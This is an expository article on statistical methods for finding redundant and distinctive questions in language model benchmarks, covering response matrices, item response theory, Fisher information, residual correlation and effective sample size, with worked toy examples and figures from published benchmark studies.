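# Redundant and Distinctive Questions in Language Model Benchmarks

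## What a benchmark question can tell us about models

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each model usually gets a single score, the share of questions it answered correctly. Some benchmarks have a few hundred questions and others more than ten thousand, and testing a model on many benchmarks takes a lot of computing time. Running one small open model through OpenCompass, a suite of more than 60 subtasks, takes about 1,000 hours of GPU time, according to *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

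Part of that expense yields little information. Benchmarks can include questions that every model passes, questions that every model fails, and large groups of questions that the same models pass and the same models fail. A question is *redundant* if results on other questions largely predict which models pass it. It is *distinctive* if it separates models in a way that the other questions do not, and does so again on a retest. The definition includes a retest because a wrong answer key or a few lucky guesses can also produce an odd result. Whether a minority of questions provides most of the information affects how short a benchmark can be and what kind of question is worth writing next.

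### The response matrix

The analysis starts from a *response matrix*, a table with one row per model and one column per question (an "item" in testing theory), holding a 1 for each right answer and a 0 for each wrong one. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,348 models and 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Most of the difficulties in interpreting such a matrix already appear with four models and five questions. Suppose a much longer test has established the ranking of the four models, from A (weakest) to D (strongest).

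| Model | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Question 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (weakest) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| D (strongest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Each column, read downwards, is that question's *response pattern*: 1111 for question 1, 0111 for question 2, and so on.

Question 1 is *saturated*. All four models pass it, so it adds a point to every total and doesn't distinguish any of the models. Question 2 separates A from the other three models, so it distinguishes three of the six possible pairs. Question 3 separates A and B from C and D, so it distinguishes four. In general, if k of n models pass a question, it distinguishes k(n − k) pairs.

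Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, applied this count to twelve models on IndiaFinBench, a benchmark of 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. All twelve models agreed on 148 questions, passing 143 and failing 5, so more than a third of the benchmark separated no pair of models. An earlier draft of the analysis had also mistakenly treated the questions that eleven of the twelve models passed as uninformative. Pall corrects this, since a nearly saturated question of this kind still separates the failing model from each of the other eleven, which is 11 of the 66 pairs.

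Question 4 repeats question 3 exactly. A count of pairs would give four for each question, but question 4 adds nothing to what the results on question 3 already show about these models. It still affects the score, because it doubles the lead that C and D gained on question 3.

Question 5 is an awkward case. Models A and C pass it, while B and D fail. Its correlation with question 3 is zero, because it is passed by one of the two models that pass question 3 and one of the two that fail it. In three of the four pairs that question 5 separates, the weaker model passes and the stronger one fails. It is also the only one of the five questions that separates C from D.

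Question 5 may measure a second ability that A and C have, or the pattern may be due to chance, with A making a lucky guess and D a chance error. Four models are too few to distinguish these explanations. If every model answered by tossing a coin, all sixteen patterns of right and wrong answers would be equally likely. Four of them have zero correlation with question 3, so luck alone would produce a question this "independent" one time in four.

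The choice between the two readings matters even in this small table. *Rank correlation* measures how well two orderings of the same models agree, with 1 for an identical order, 0 for no relation and −1 for a complete reversal. The usual versions are Spearman's rho, which correlates the models' positions in the two orderings, and Kendall's tau, which compares the number of model pairs in the same order in both with the number in opposite orders. Spearman's rho between the five-question totals and the true order is 0.74, because question 5 has tied A with B and lifted C above D. The other four questions give 0.95, as do questions 2 and 3 alone. Both values fall short of 1 because C and D tie.

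The ones and zeros in such a table depend on the scoring rule as well as on the models. Pall scored the same answers twice, once by strict text matching and once by another language model's judgment, and the two rankings of the twelve models had a Spearman's rho of −0.273. With so few models, that is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but even a correlation of zero would mean that the two rankings did not agree. A question's response pattern may therefore change when only the grading changes.

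### Difficulty and discrimination

The older branch of testing theory describes a question with two numbers calculated from the matrix. The *difficulty index* is the share of models that got the question right, so a higher number means an easier question. The *question-total correlation* is the correlation between success on the question and the models' total scores. Careful users leave the question out of the total, since otherwise it correlates partly with itself. Questions 3 and 5 both have a difficulty index of 0.5, but their correlations, calculated this way, are 0.90 and −0.19. The correlation is undefined for question 1 because every model got it right, so the results don't vary.

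The same contrast appears in real benchmarks. *MMLU* is a widely used multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) reports these statistics for 66 models on 567 of its questions. One question had a correlation of 0.84, while two others had correlations near zero or negative, with some models that did well on the rest of the benchmark doing worse on them. The paper lists several possible causes of such low correlations, including ambiguous wording, a wrong answer key, and a sub-ability that the total score barely reflects. The correlation alone does not identify which cause applies.

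*Discrimination*, in the sense used from here on, is how sharply the chance of a right answer rises with the ability of the model. Estimating it takes *item response theory*, a family of statistical models that infer the ability of each language model and the properties of each question together from the response matrix. The workhorse is the two-parameter model:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here P is the probability that a model of ability θ answers correctly. The difficulty b is on the same scale as θ and is the ability at which P is one half. Unlike the difficulty index, b is higher for harder questions. The discrimination a sets how steep the curve is around b. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) fitted this equation to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks, and most work on question selection uses it or a close variant.

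From a and b one can compute how much a single question narrows the estimate of a model's ability, at a given level of ability. This quantity is the question's *Fisher information*, a²P(1 − P). Take a model of average ability, θ = 0, and three questions:

| Question | a | b | P at θ = 0 | Fisher information at θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp and well matched | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Flat | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
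| Sharp but far too hard | 2 | 3 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

The formula squares the discrimination, so doubling it quadruples the information at θ = b, a strong effect that *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) also emphasizes. The other factor, P(1 − P), is largest when the model is equally likely to pass or fail, and it shrinks towards zero when either outcome is almost certain. A question therefore gives at most a²/4 of information, which it does when the model's ability equals the question's difficulty. The hard question in the table would reach its maximum of 1.00 for a model at θ = 3, while the question that was well matched at θ = 0 would drop to 0.01 for that model.

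Information adds up across questions, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one over the square root of the total. Reducing that error to 0.2 for the average model takes 25 questions like the sharp one, 400 like the flat one, or about 2,500 like the one that is far too hard. These counts hold only if ability accounts for all the correlation between questions. If some correlation remains, the effective number of questions is smaller than the actual number, as is probably the case for questions 3 and 4 in the toy matrix.

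The two-parameter model is also poorly suited to distinctive questions because, as Luo and colleagues point out, it ranks language models in the same order on every question. A language model with a higher θ always has a higher predicted chance of answering correctly. The two-parameter model therefore cannot represent a question that A passes and D fails because A has some other skill. Fitting it to question 5 would typically give a discrimination near zero, the same result as for a question with a garbled answer key.

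Yet models of equal overall strength differ in where they succeed. OpenBuddy and Smaug, two of the models that Luo and colleagues examined, are both built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, and their totals differ by seven right answers out of 5,761. OpenBuddy is better at putting adjectives in their proper order and Smaug is better at logical deductions about three objects, but a single ability score doesn't show that difference.

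An evaluator may not want to keep every repeatable difference between models. Two variants of Mistral 7B scored almost the same on 250 questions about humorous misspellings of names, with 109 and 113 correct answers. But one did about 30 percentage points better than the other when the correct option was A, and about 35 points worse when it was C. These questions separate the two models quite strongly, but the difference seems to reflect a preference for certain letters more than a sense of humour.

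### Three things that go by the name of redundancy

In writing about benchmarks, a "redundant" question can be one that separates no models, one that separates the same models as another question, or one that reads like another question. In the example, question 1 is redundant in the first sense and question 4 in the second. The matrix alone cannot show whether any of the five questions have similar wording.

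Wang and colleagues give formulas for two of these. Their text redundancy is the similarity between two questions' *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Their ranking redundancy is the correlation between two columns of the response matrix. Neither formula identifies saturated questions, since a constant column has no correlation with anything. When they average ranking redundancy over a benchmark, they ignore its sign, so the patterns 0011 and 1100 would count as wholly redundant. This is right for prediction, because each pattern determines the other, but the two would cancel out in a total score.

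Their method for shrinking a benchmark discards a question if it resembles an earlier one too closely by either measure, so similar wording alone is enough. The evidence for treating wording this way is weak. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, tested whether questions with similar wording also had similar response patterns. They found a significant relationship on only one of four benchmarks, a news summarisation task. They found no significant relationship on ANLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. However, human annotators had written down why models got the ANLI questions wrong, and questions with similar explanations did tend to have similar response patterns. For example, the same models tended to fail questions that needed a little arithmetic. The study used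 only 8 to 14 models per benchmark, so the three null results are not strong evidence that wording and response patterns are unrelated.

The larger matrix supports the same conclusion. Luo and colleagues placed models and questions on a common map, where nearby questions favour similar models. The 250 questions of one navigation task formed two separate clusters, one containing the 145 questions whose answer is "No" and the other the 105 whose answer is "Yes". The two clusters separated the models in different ways, even though a text filter might well remove some of these questions as near-copies.

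Crude measures of similarity can also fail when they compare the wording of questions. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) introduces RedundantQA, a test set for similarity measures. Each reference question comes with two paraphrases that test the same knowledge and two look-alikes that share its words but test something else. A measure based on vocabulary would discard the look-alikes as redundant instead of the paraphrases.

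### Which long tail?

The claim that a benchmark's information lies in a "long tail" of questions is just as ambiguous. It can mean that a few questions have very high discrimination. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted the two-parameter model to six safety benchmarks, counting a safe response as a "right" answer. On three of them (WMDP-Bio, SafetyBench and AIR-Bench 2024), median discrimination was low and a few questions discriminated highly. The standard deviation of discrimination on these three was 0.92 to 0.97 times the mean. On SimpleSafety, which has only 100 questions, it was 0.46 times the mean, so discrimination varied much less between questions. Because information grows with the square of discrimination, the questions in such a tail provide a larger share of the information than a plot of the discriminations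 suggests.

The phrase can also mean that a few questions have unusual response patterns, as question 5 does. These are close to the opposite of the highly discriminating questions that Spagliardi and colleagues describe, because a statistical model with one ability scale gives them a discrimination near zero. Someone who selects questions by Fisher information will therefore keep the highly discriminating questions and discard the unusual ones.

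Or it can mean that a few questions are extremely hard. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level questions, and *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) estimates that the difficulties of its multiple-choice questions range from −2.06 to 5.67, with a median of only 0.41. The hardest questions are not necessarily the most informative. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 frontier models and found almost no correlation between difficulty and discrimination on questions with an answer key. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) found that the mathematics subjects in MMLU are relatively hard but separate models less well than most other subjects.

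Some extreme difficulty estimates may be artifacts, because a question that fails to separate models can appear extremely hard. In the form of the model that *Joint Estimation* uses, difficulty is a ratio with discrimination as its denominator, so it becomes unstable as discrimination approaches zero. With a numerator of 0.5, a discrimination of 1 gives a difficulty of 0.5, while a discrimination of 0.05 gives a difficulty of 10.

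### Every property depends on the models tested

How well a question separates models depends on which models are tested, even when the question stays the same. If we remove A and B from the toy matrix and keep the two strongest models, questions 2, 3 and 4 become saturated along with question 1. Only question 5, the one whose meaning was in doubt, still separates the models. If we instead add a fifth model that fails everything to the original four, question 1 goes from separating no pairs to separating four.

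The same holds for the fitted quantities. Hofmann and colleagues simulated a model whose ability rises steadily during training and tracked how informative each question in HellaSwag, a test of common sense, was. Very easy questions were the most informative at the start, and very hard ones at the end. They also note that questions that none of the *calibration models* (the models whose answers supplied the estimates) solved all get effectively the same maximum difficulty, so the fit cannot rank them for a stronger new model. Spagliardi and colleagues warn against treating difficulty and discrimination as intrinsic properties of a question. Li and colleagues advise recalculating which questions are informative as models' abilities shift.

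*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reports difficulty and discrimination estimates for 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, based on a pool of 122 models. The estimates stayed fairly stable when the researchers resampled the pool and when they left out each developer's models in turn. This gives some reassurance that the estimates won't quickly become outdated, but a new and stronger generation of models would be a harder test than changing the mix of existing ones.

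## Theory: why questions repeat one another and what repetition is worth

### Why response patterns look alike

Much of the similarity between questions' response patterns comes from differences in the models' overall ability. Because strong models answer far more questions correctly than weak ones, results on two questions can correlate even if one is about chemistry and the other about contract law. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, gave 500 MMLU questions to 24 models and extracted the strongest common pattern from the response matrix. The models' scores on this pattern correlated at 0.94 with their accuracy, so the pattern essentially reflected overall ability.

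Scores on whole benchmarks are also correlated. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the results of 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for a set of five benchmarks, compared with the 40–60% that psychologists usually attribute to general intelligence in people. Studies disagree about whether one factor is enough, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work that settled on two or three. These percentages refer to benchmark totals. Single questions correlate far more weakly, and the Spearman–Brown formula below shows why.

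Saturation also makes questions look alike, though in a less interesting way. If 98% of models pass each of two questions, their response patterns must match for at least 96% of the models, whatever the questions are about. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), which examined 60 benchmarks from developers' technical reports, notes that many quickly stop differentiating the best models. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, lasted longer than most, but Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) now describes it as "clearly saturated".

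Similar difficulty also makes unsaturated questions look alike. In the toy matrix, questions 2 and 3 both follow the true order of the models perfectly, but they correlate at only 0.58 because they divide the models at different points. Questions 3 and 4 divide them at the same point and correlate at 1.

Benchmark developers often create repetition by generating many questions from one template. GSM-Symbolic, for example, turns grade-school word problems into templates and fills each one in many times. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) ran a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic and repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems. The standard deviation of the model's score across draws was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with ten variants each. The template explained about three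 quarters of the variation in success between problems, so a second variant of a template added little information.

*DiagnosticIQ*, a test of advice on industrial maintenance, is a more extreme case. De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) generated its 6,690 multiple-choice questions from 118 rules written by engineers, and estimate that the questions are worth about 130 independent ones.

Questions with a common origin aren't always redundant. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from 12 Python repositories. Qiu found that, for a typical system, the repository a task came from explained only about 3% of the variation in outcomes, and about 1% after allowing for task difficulty. Shared origin is still a good reason to check for redundancy.

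The tested models resemble one another too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. Among 71 models on HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford, they did so about 60% of the time, while random choice among three wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

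A response matrix records both wrong answers as 0, so it doesn't directly show this agreement. But models that have learned the same mistakes will tend to have similar rows, and similar rows make the matrix less informative than its size suggests. If 100 models are really 20 groups of five identical ones, two unrelated questions will show chance correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.23, the value for 20 models, instead of 0.10. There is a small case of this in Ali's matrix, where a weak pattern remained after Ali allowed for skill and answer letters but faded when Ali dropped one model from each of two near-duplicate pairs (Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini, and Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B).

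Similarity within model families is probably only part of the explanation. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gave 15 small models a set of Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities. On measures that limit the influence of extreme questions, two models' errors correlated at 0.64 to 0.67 on average, and models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than the rest. Similar training text, the way the questions were written, and wrong answer keys could all produce such a correlation. Wrong keys seem to be a minor cause here, since removing the 5.5% of questions that an audit flagged changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%.

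Answer format can also link questions that have nothing else in common. One of Ali's models, Llama-3.2-1B, answered "A" 81% of the time, so it tended to pass the questions whose right answer was A and fail the others. Across all 24 models, the strongest pattern after overall skill depended on the letter of the right answer. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern moved with the letter and barely followed the question. Llama-3.2-1B accounted for most of the pattern's strength.

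### Correlation that makes measurement possible

A good benchmark needs some correlation between its questions. If no two questions correlated, a model's score on one half of the benchmark would not help predict its score on the other half, and the total score would not measure any common ability.

In testing theory, the *reliability* of a score is the correlation we would expect between scores on two equivalent versions of the test. Charles Spearman and William Brown independently published a formula in 1910 for how reliability changes with length:

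r_k = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Here r is the reliability of the current test, and k is the factor by which the test grows. If a 50-question test has a reliability of 0.6, a comparable 100-question test (k = 2) will have 1.2 / 1.6 = 0.75, and a 200-question test will have about 0.86.

The starting test can also be a single question, in which case r is the typical correlation between two questions. If r is only 0.1, ten questions have a reliability of 0.53, a hundred have 0.92, and a thousand have 0.99. Ability affects all the answers in the same direction, so its contribution to the total grows in proportion to k, while independent luck partly cancels and grows only with the square root of k. Benchmark totals can therefore correlate strongly even when their questions barely do. If r is 0, the formula gives a reliability of zero at every length.

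Asking a model the same question several times also reduces noise, but only the noise from answers that vary between runs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates this from the noise that comes from the choice of questions. In Miller's worked example, where the chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, asking every question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because repeats don't reduce the noise from the choice of questions.

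### The cost of residual correlation

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that ability is the only thing the questions share. Answers to ten rewordings of one question about whales would correlate strongly, so the test would look very reliable, but the score would mainly reflect whether a model can answer that one question.

Analysts detect this problem by first removing the part of each result that ability explains. If the item response model gives a language model a 70% chance on a question, a right answer leaves a residual of 0.3 and a wrong answer leaves −0.7. The *residual correlation* between two questions is the correlation of these residuals across language models. When it is positive, language models that do better than predicted on one question tend to do so on the other.

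The cost follows from the variance of an average. Take n questions whose errors all have variance σ², and let every pair have the same residual correlation ρ. The sum of the errors contains n variances, each equal to σ², and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average error:

σ²/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With m fully independent questions, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the *effective number of questions*:

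n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ and never passes it, provided that ρ is positive.

| Actual questions | Worth at ρ = 0.1 | Worth at ρ = 0.01 | Worth at ρ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 91 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99 | 909 |
| Ceiling | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

A correlation of 0.01 is too small to see in a scatter plot, but it halves the value of 100 questions and removes nine tenths of the value of 1,000. The benchmark reaches half its ceiling at about 1/ρ questions, and each question added after that is worth less than a quarter of an independent one.

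Correlation between questions hurts in this formula but helps in Spearman–Brown, although the same fraction appears in both. It helps when the questions share an ability, because combining them makes the signal clearer, and hurts when they share an error, because that error accumulates.

Survey statisticians call the denominator, 1 + (n − 1)ρ, the *design effect* and use it when they interview several people from each household or village. Qiu traces it to Leslie Kish's 1965 book *Survey Sampling*. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, applied the design effect to language models that graded the same answer ten times. On the balanced half of their data, repeated grades correlated at 0.50 to 0.93, so ten grades carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

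In benchmarks, the correlation usually occurs within groups of questions, such as those about the same passage. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which add up the shared deviations within each group instead of assuming that they cancel. The table gives the ratio of clustered to ordinary standard errors that Miller measured with Anthropic models. The last column is the number of questions divided by the square of that ratio.

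| Benchmark | What a group shares | Questions | Groups | Ratio of standard errors | Worth in independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | A reading passage | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | A reading passage | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |
| MGSM | One problem in several languages | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H and, by this measure, is worth about a third as much.

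When questions come in groups, the ceiling depends on whether additional questions come from existing groups or new ones. Qiu's estimate of ρ within a GSM-Symbolic template is 0.74, so ten variants from each of ten templates are worth 100 / 7.66, or about 13 independent problems. No number of further variants of the same ten templates would be worth 14. New templates would raise the total, with no fixed ceiling as long as authors can keep writing them. Evaluators who ignore the grouping will be badly overconfident. When Qiu calculated ordinary 95% confidence intervals for the sets drawn from ten templates, only about half contained the true score.

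These group correlations differ from residual correlation because they describe how much one model's score depends on which groups the evaluator happened to draw, and groups can differ simply because some are harder. Qiu shows this with MATH-500, a mathematics test whose problems have no recorded common source. Grouping the problems by subject and level still gives a correlation of 0.40, but the extra variation disappears when every draw has the same mix of subjects and levels. A hard group also lowers every model's score, so much of its effect cancels when evaluators compare models on the same questions. The correlation that remains after allowing for both ability and difficulty is therefore more relevant to ranking models.

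### Estimates of the residual correlation

The largest set of estimates comes from Li, Tang and colleagues' *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025). They fitted item response models to five benchmarks, using answers from between 3,467 and 4,680 language models, after removing questions that nearly all models passed or that barely correlated with the total score. The remaining questions had an average residual correlation of between 0.002 on GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and 0.011 on ARC (school science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). Only 0.2% to 2.1% of question pairs had an adjusted residual correlation above 0.20, probably because they shared a template or a topic.

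Li, Tang and colleagues conclude that the questions are reasonably independent. That is fair for a typical pair, but even a small average dependence between pairs adds up over a long test. Putting 0.011 into the formula makes the 627 remaining TruthfulQA questions equivalent to about 80 independent ones. The 1,306 GSM8K questions are equivalent to about 360, though rounding in the published 0.002 alone means the figure could be anywhere from about 310 to 440. These conversions are rough because they assume that every question is equally informative and that one average describes all pairs.

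A small, informal exercise posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026 gave a lower figure for Omni-MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, using about 1,000 questions and 70 models. If the formula is right, the ratio of actual to effective questions should rise in a straight line as the benchmark grows, with slope ρ. The author was surprised to find that it did. The fit to the whole dataset gave a ρ of about 0.0008 and a ceiling of about 1,263 effective questions. At that ρ, 1,000 questions are worth about 556 independent ones.

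Estimates of ρ from small samples of questions were very unstable. The estimate was 0.0029 with 50 questions and 0.0016 with 100, each with a standard deviation of 0.0030. With 200 questions it was 0.0015, with a standard deviation of 0.0010. Within one standard deviation of the 50-question estimate, the ceiling could be as low as about 170 or not exist at all. The author had hoped to predict the value of a full benchmark from its first 200 questions, which would save money where experts must write each question, but concluded that this was hard to do.

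Even with the whole dataset, the estimated ceiling depended on the method. Averaging the residual correlations directly gave 0.0019, for a ceiling of 518, and weighting them by Fisher information gave 0.0013, for a ceiling of 746. The derivation also treats all questions as equally informative, which the author calls completely false, and uses differences between models in place of the uncertainty about one model. Because the ability scale came from Omni-MATH itself, anything that all its questions have in common counted as ability. An evaluator who wanted to measure general reasoning might regard some of this, such as practice with competition problems, as error.

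Still, a ρ this small is evidence against most questions being worthless once we allow for ability. Even at 0.0019, the least favourable of the three whole-dataset estimates, 1,000 questions are worth about 345 independent ones. TruthfulQA's 627 questions are worth only 80, but the formula treats all questions alike, so each is partly redundant and a random 100 would be worth about 48. The result doesn't mean that 80 particular questions carry all the information. A minority of questions could still carry most of it because some discriminate much better than others, but that is separate from residual correlation.

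### How many questions a comparison needs

For independent questions with right-or-wrong scoring, the standard error of a model's score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of right answers. At 80% accuracy, this is 4 percentage points for 100 random questions and about 1.3 points for 1,000. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far on each side, so the shorter test gives roughly 72% to 88% and the longer one 77.5% to 82.5%. Halving the error takes four times as many questions.

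The formula works poorly for very short tests. A model that gets 20 out of 20 would have a standard error of zero, which would imply that 20 questions had measured its accuracy exactly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this kind of interval, which relies on the central limit theorem, for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. The figure of 4 points for 100 questions is therefore approximate.

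Evaluators usually want to compare models, and the noise in a comparison depends on whether both models answered the same questions. If two models each score around 80% on separate random sets of 100 questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 5.7 points. Giving both models the same set removes the chance that one gets an easier test. If their scores vary equally and correlate at 0.5 across questions, using the same set halves the variance of the difference. Similarity between models therefore makes comparisons more precise, though it also helps to make response patterns repetitive.

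The number of questions needed then depends heavily on the gap between the models. In Miller's formula, it is proportional to 1/δ², where δ is the gap to be detected. Miller's example uses a variance of 1/9 for the question-by-question differences, and detecting a 3-point gap with 80% probability at a 5% false-positive rate then takes about 969 independent questions. Miller derives the 1/9 from a correlation of 0.5, which would give 1/12 and about 727 questions, but the table below keeps the published value. The example also assumes no randomness in the answers. With one right-or-wrong answer per question, Miller's variance figures imply four times as many questions, or about 3,900.

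| True gap between two models | Questions needed, no answer noise | Questions needed, one answer each |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points | about 10 | about 40 |
| 10 points | about 90 | about 350 |
| 3 points | about 970 | about 3,900 |
| 1 point | about 8,700 | about 35,000 |

The number of questions in the top row is well below the few hundred for which the approximation is safe, but the trend doesn't depend on it. If the models in a comparison range from tiny to very large, a few dozen questions may put nearly all of them in the right order. The same questions would be almost useless for choosing between two leading models a point apart. A short test that reproduces a ranking with a high rank correlation may therefore succeed mostly because the models differ so much in ability.

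Residual correlation makes the close comparisons even harder, because the table's counts assume independent questions. If the per-question differences between two models have a residual correlation of 0.01, the benchmark can never provide more information than 100 independent questions would. Even without answer noise, the smallest gap it could reliably detect would be about 9 points, however many questions it had. At a correlation of 0.001, the limit would be about 3 points.

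## Response records: how unevenly information is spread across questions

*Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative* (Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues, 2021) proposes a leaderboard model that uses a system's skill and a question's difficulty to predict whether the system will answer correctly. The paper uses this model to look for informative questions and annotation errors. Spagliardi and colleagues credit it with a stronger result, that fewer than 10% of questions determine most of a leaderboard. The paper's abstract gives no such figure, and the claim is hard to assess because "determine" could mean separating pairs of models, providing Fisher information, or reproducing the final ranking. Published response matrices allow a rough check of each meaning, and the results differ.

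### Pairs separated on 406 regulation questions

Pall's IndiaFinBench is a good first example because analysing it takes only counting. Its 406 questions come from 34 documents issued by India's securities regulator and central bank. They test whether models can interpret rules, do arithmetic, put events in order and spot contradictions. Pall gave them to twelve models, from Gemma 3 4B, which ran on a consumer graphics card, to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table groups the questions by how many of the 66 pairs of models each one separates.

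| Models that passed | Questions | Share of benchmark | Pairs separated by each | Share of all separations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None or all 12 | 148 | 36.5% | 0 | 0% |
| 1 or 11 | 72 | 17.7% | 11 | about 13% |
| 2, 3 or 10 | 52 | 12.8% | 20–27 | about 18% |
| 4 to 9 | 134 | 33.0% | 27–36 | 68.9% |

A third of the questions produce over two thirds of the separations. Much of this unevenness comes from the 148 questions that separate no models. The concentration is fairly mild among the other 258, where the 134 most evenly split questions make up 52% of the questions and produce 69% of the separations.

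A count of separated pairs can't produce a very long tail, because the best possible question separates 36 pairs, just over three times the minimum of 11 for a question that separates any. Pall's average of 22.9% of pairs per question implies about 6,140 separations in total. Forty questions, just under 10% of the benchmark, could account for at most 1,440, which is less than a quarter. Reaching half would take at least 86 questions. On this reading, the 10% claim is false for IndiaFinBench.

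The count also has two weaknesses as a measure of information. It does not account for direction, so a question that weak models pass and strong models fail counts as much as one with the opposite pattern. It also counts repeated patterns in full, as with question 4 in the toy matrix. Some repetition is likely here, since one document supplied 63 of the questions. When Pall resampled groups of linked documents instead of single questions, the number of model pairs with significantly different scores fell from 36 to 29.

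The counts in the table fit only strict text matching, although Pall describes the 148 unanimous questions as uninformative "under any scoring rule". Strict matching marked 968 of the 4,872 answers wrong, while the judge model marked only 387 wrong. The table requires at least 402 wrong answers, because each of the 134 evenly split questions has at least three, so the judge's verdicts could not have produced it. Each wrong answer can add at most 11 separations, so those verdicts would yield at most 4,257, about 30% below the strict total. Some of the information in the strict matrix is therefore probably about formatting, such as writing "50%" where the answer key has "fifty per cent". The judge also made mistakes, so its matrix isn't entirely correct either.

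Authors would benefit from knowing in advance which questions will separate models. Pall labelled each question easy, medium or hard by its number of reasoning steps, but accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three of the twelve models.

Task type was more useful. Scores on the arithmetic questions ranged from 48.9% to 84.8%, the widest spread of the four types. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest score, and its score on the whole benchmark rose from 76% to 95% under the judge, so part of that spread may again be due to formatting. The contradiction questions separated the models least. The right answer to 53 of those 62 questions is "No", so a program that always answered "No" would score 85.5%, and the models averaged only 91.5%.

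### Discrimination on six safety benchmarks

Fisher information can be much more concentrated in a few questions than a count of pairs can, because it grows with the square of a question's discrimination. Spagliardi and colleagues took the responses for four of their six safety benchmarks from HELM Safety, a public set of results, and tested 29 models themselves on the other two, SafetyBench and WMDP-Bio. WMDP-Bio tests biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, so a wrong answer counts as safe, and a model may score as safe because it knows little biology.

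The researchers summarised the unevenness of each benchmark with the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation of the discriminations divided by their mean. Relating this to the 10% claim requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution. The last column of the table is based on a lognormal curve, a common skewed shape that was also the starting assumption in their software, before any data was used. The column shows the share of the total squared discrimination, and so of the questions' maximum possible information, that the most discriminating tenth of questions would account for.

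| Benchmark | Models | Questions | Coefficient of variation | Share held by the top 10% (rough) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 29 | 1,273 | 0.97 | 64% |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | 0.93 | 62% |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 0.92 | 61% |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 0.69 | 49% |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 0.61 | 44% |
| SimpleSafety | 77 | 100 | 0.46 | 34% |

By this measure, a tenth of the questions could well hold most of the information on the three benchmarks with long tails, though not on SimpleSafety. The AIR-Bench figure is the most trustworthy of the three because it is based on 82 models. With only 29 models, chance can make an ordinary question appear to distinguish between models very well, and this will happen often among 11,435 questions.

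Anthropic Red Team shows a different kind of concentration. It consists of 1,000 attempts by people to provoke harmful answers, and 67 of the 77 models responded safely to more than 95% of them. Each of these 67 models failed fewer than 50 questions, so any two of them disagree on fewer than 100. More than 90% of the benchmark therefore has no effect on which of the two scores higher. But the questions that do have an effect vary from pair to pair, so this doesn't mean that a fixed tenth of the benchmark could replace the whole.

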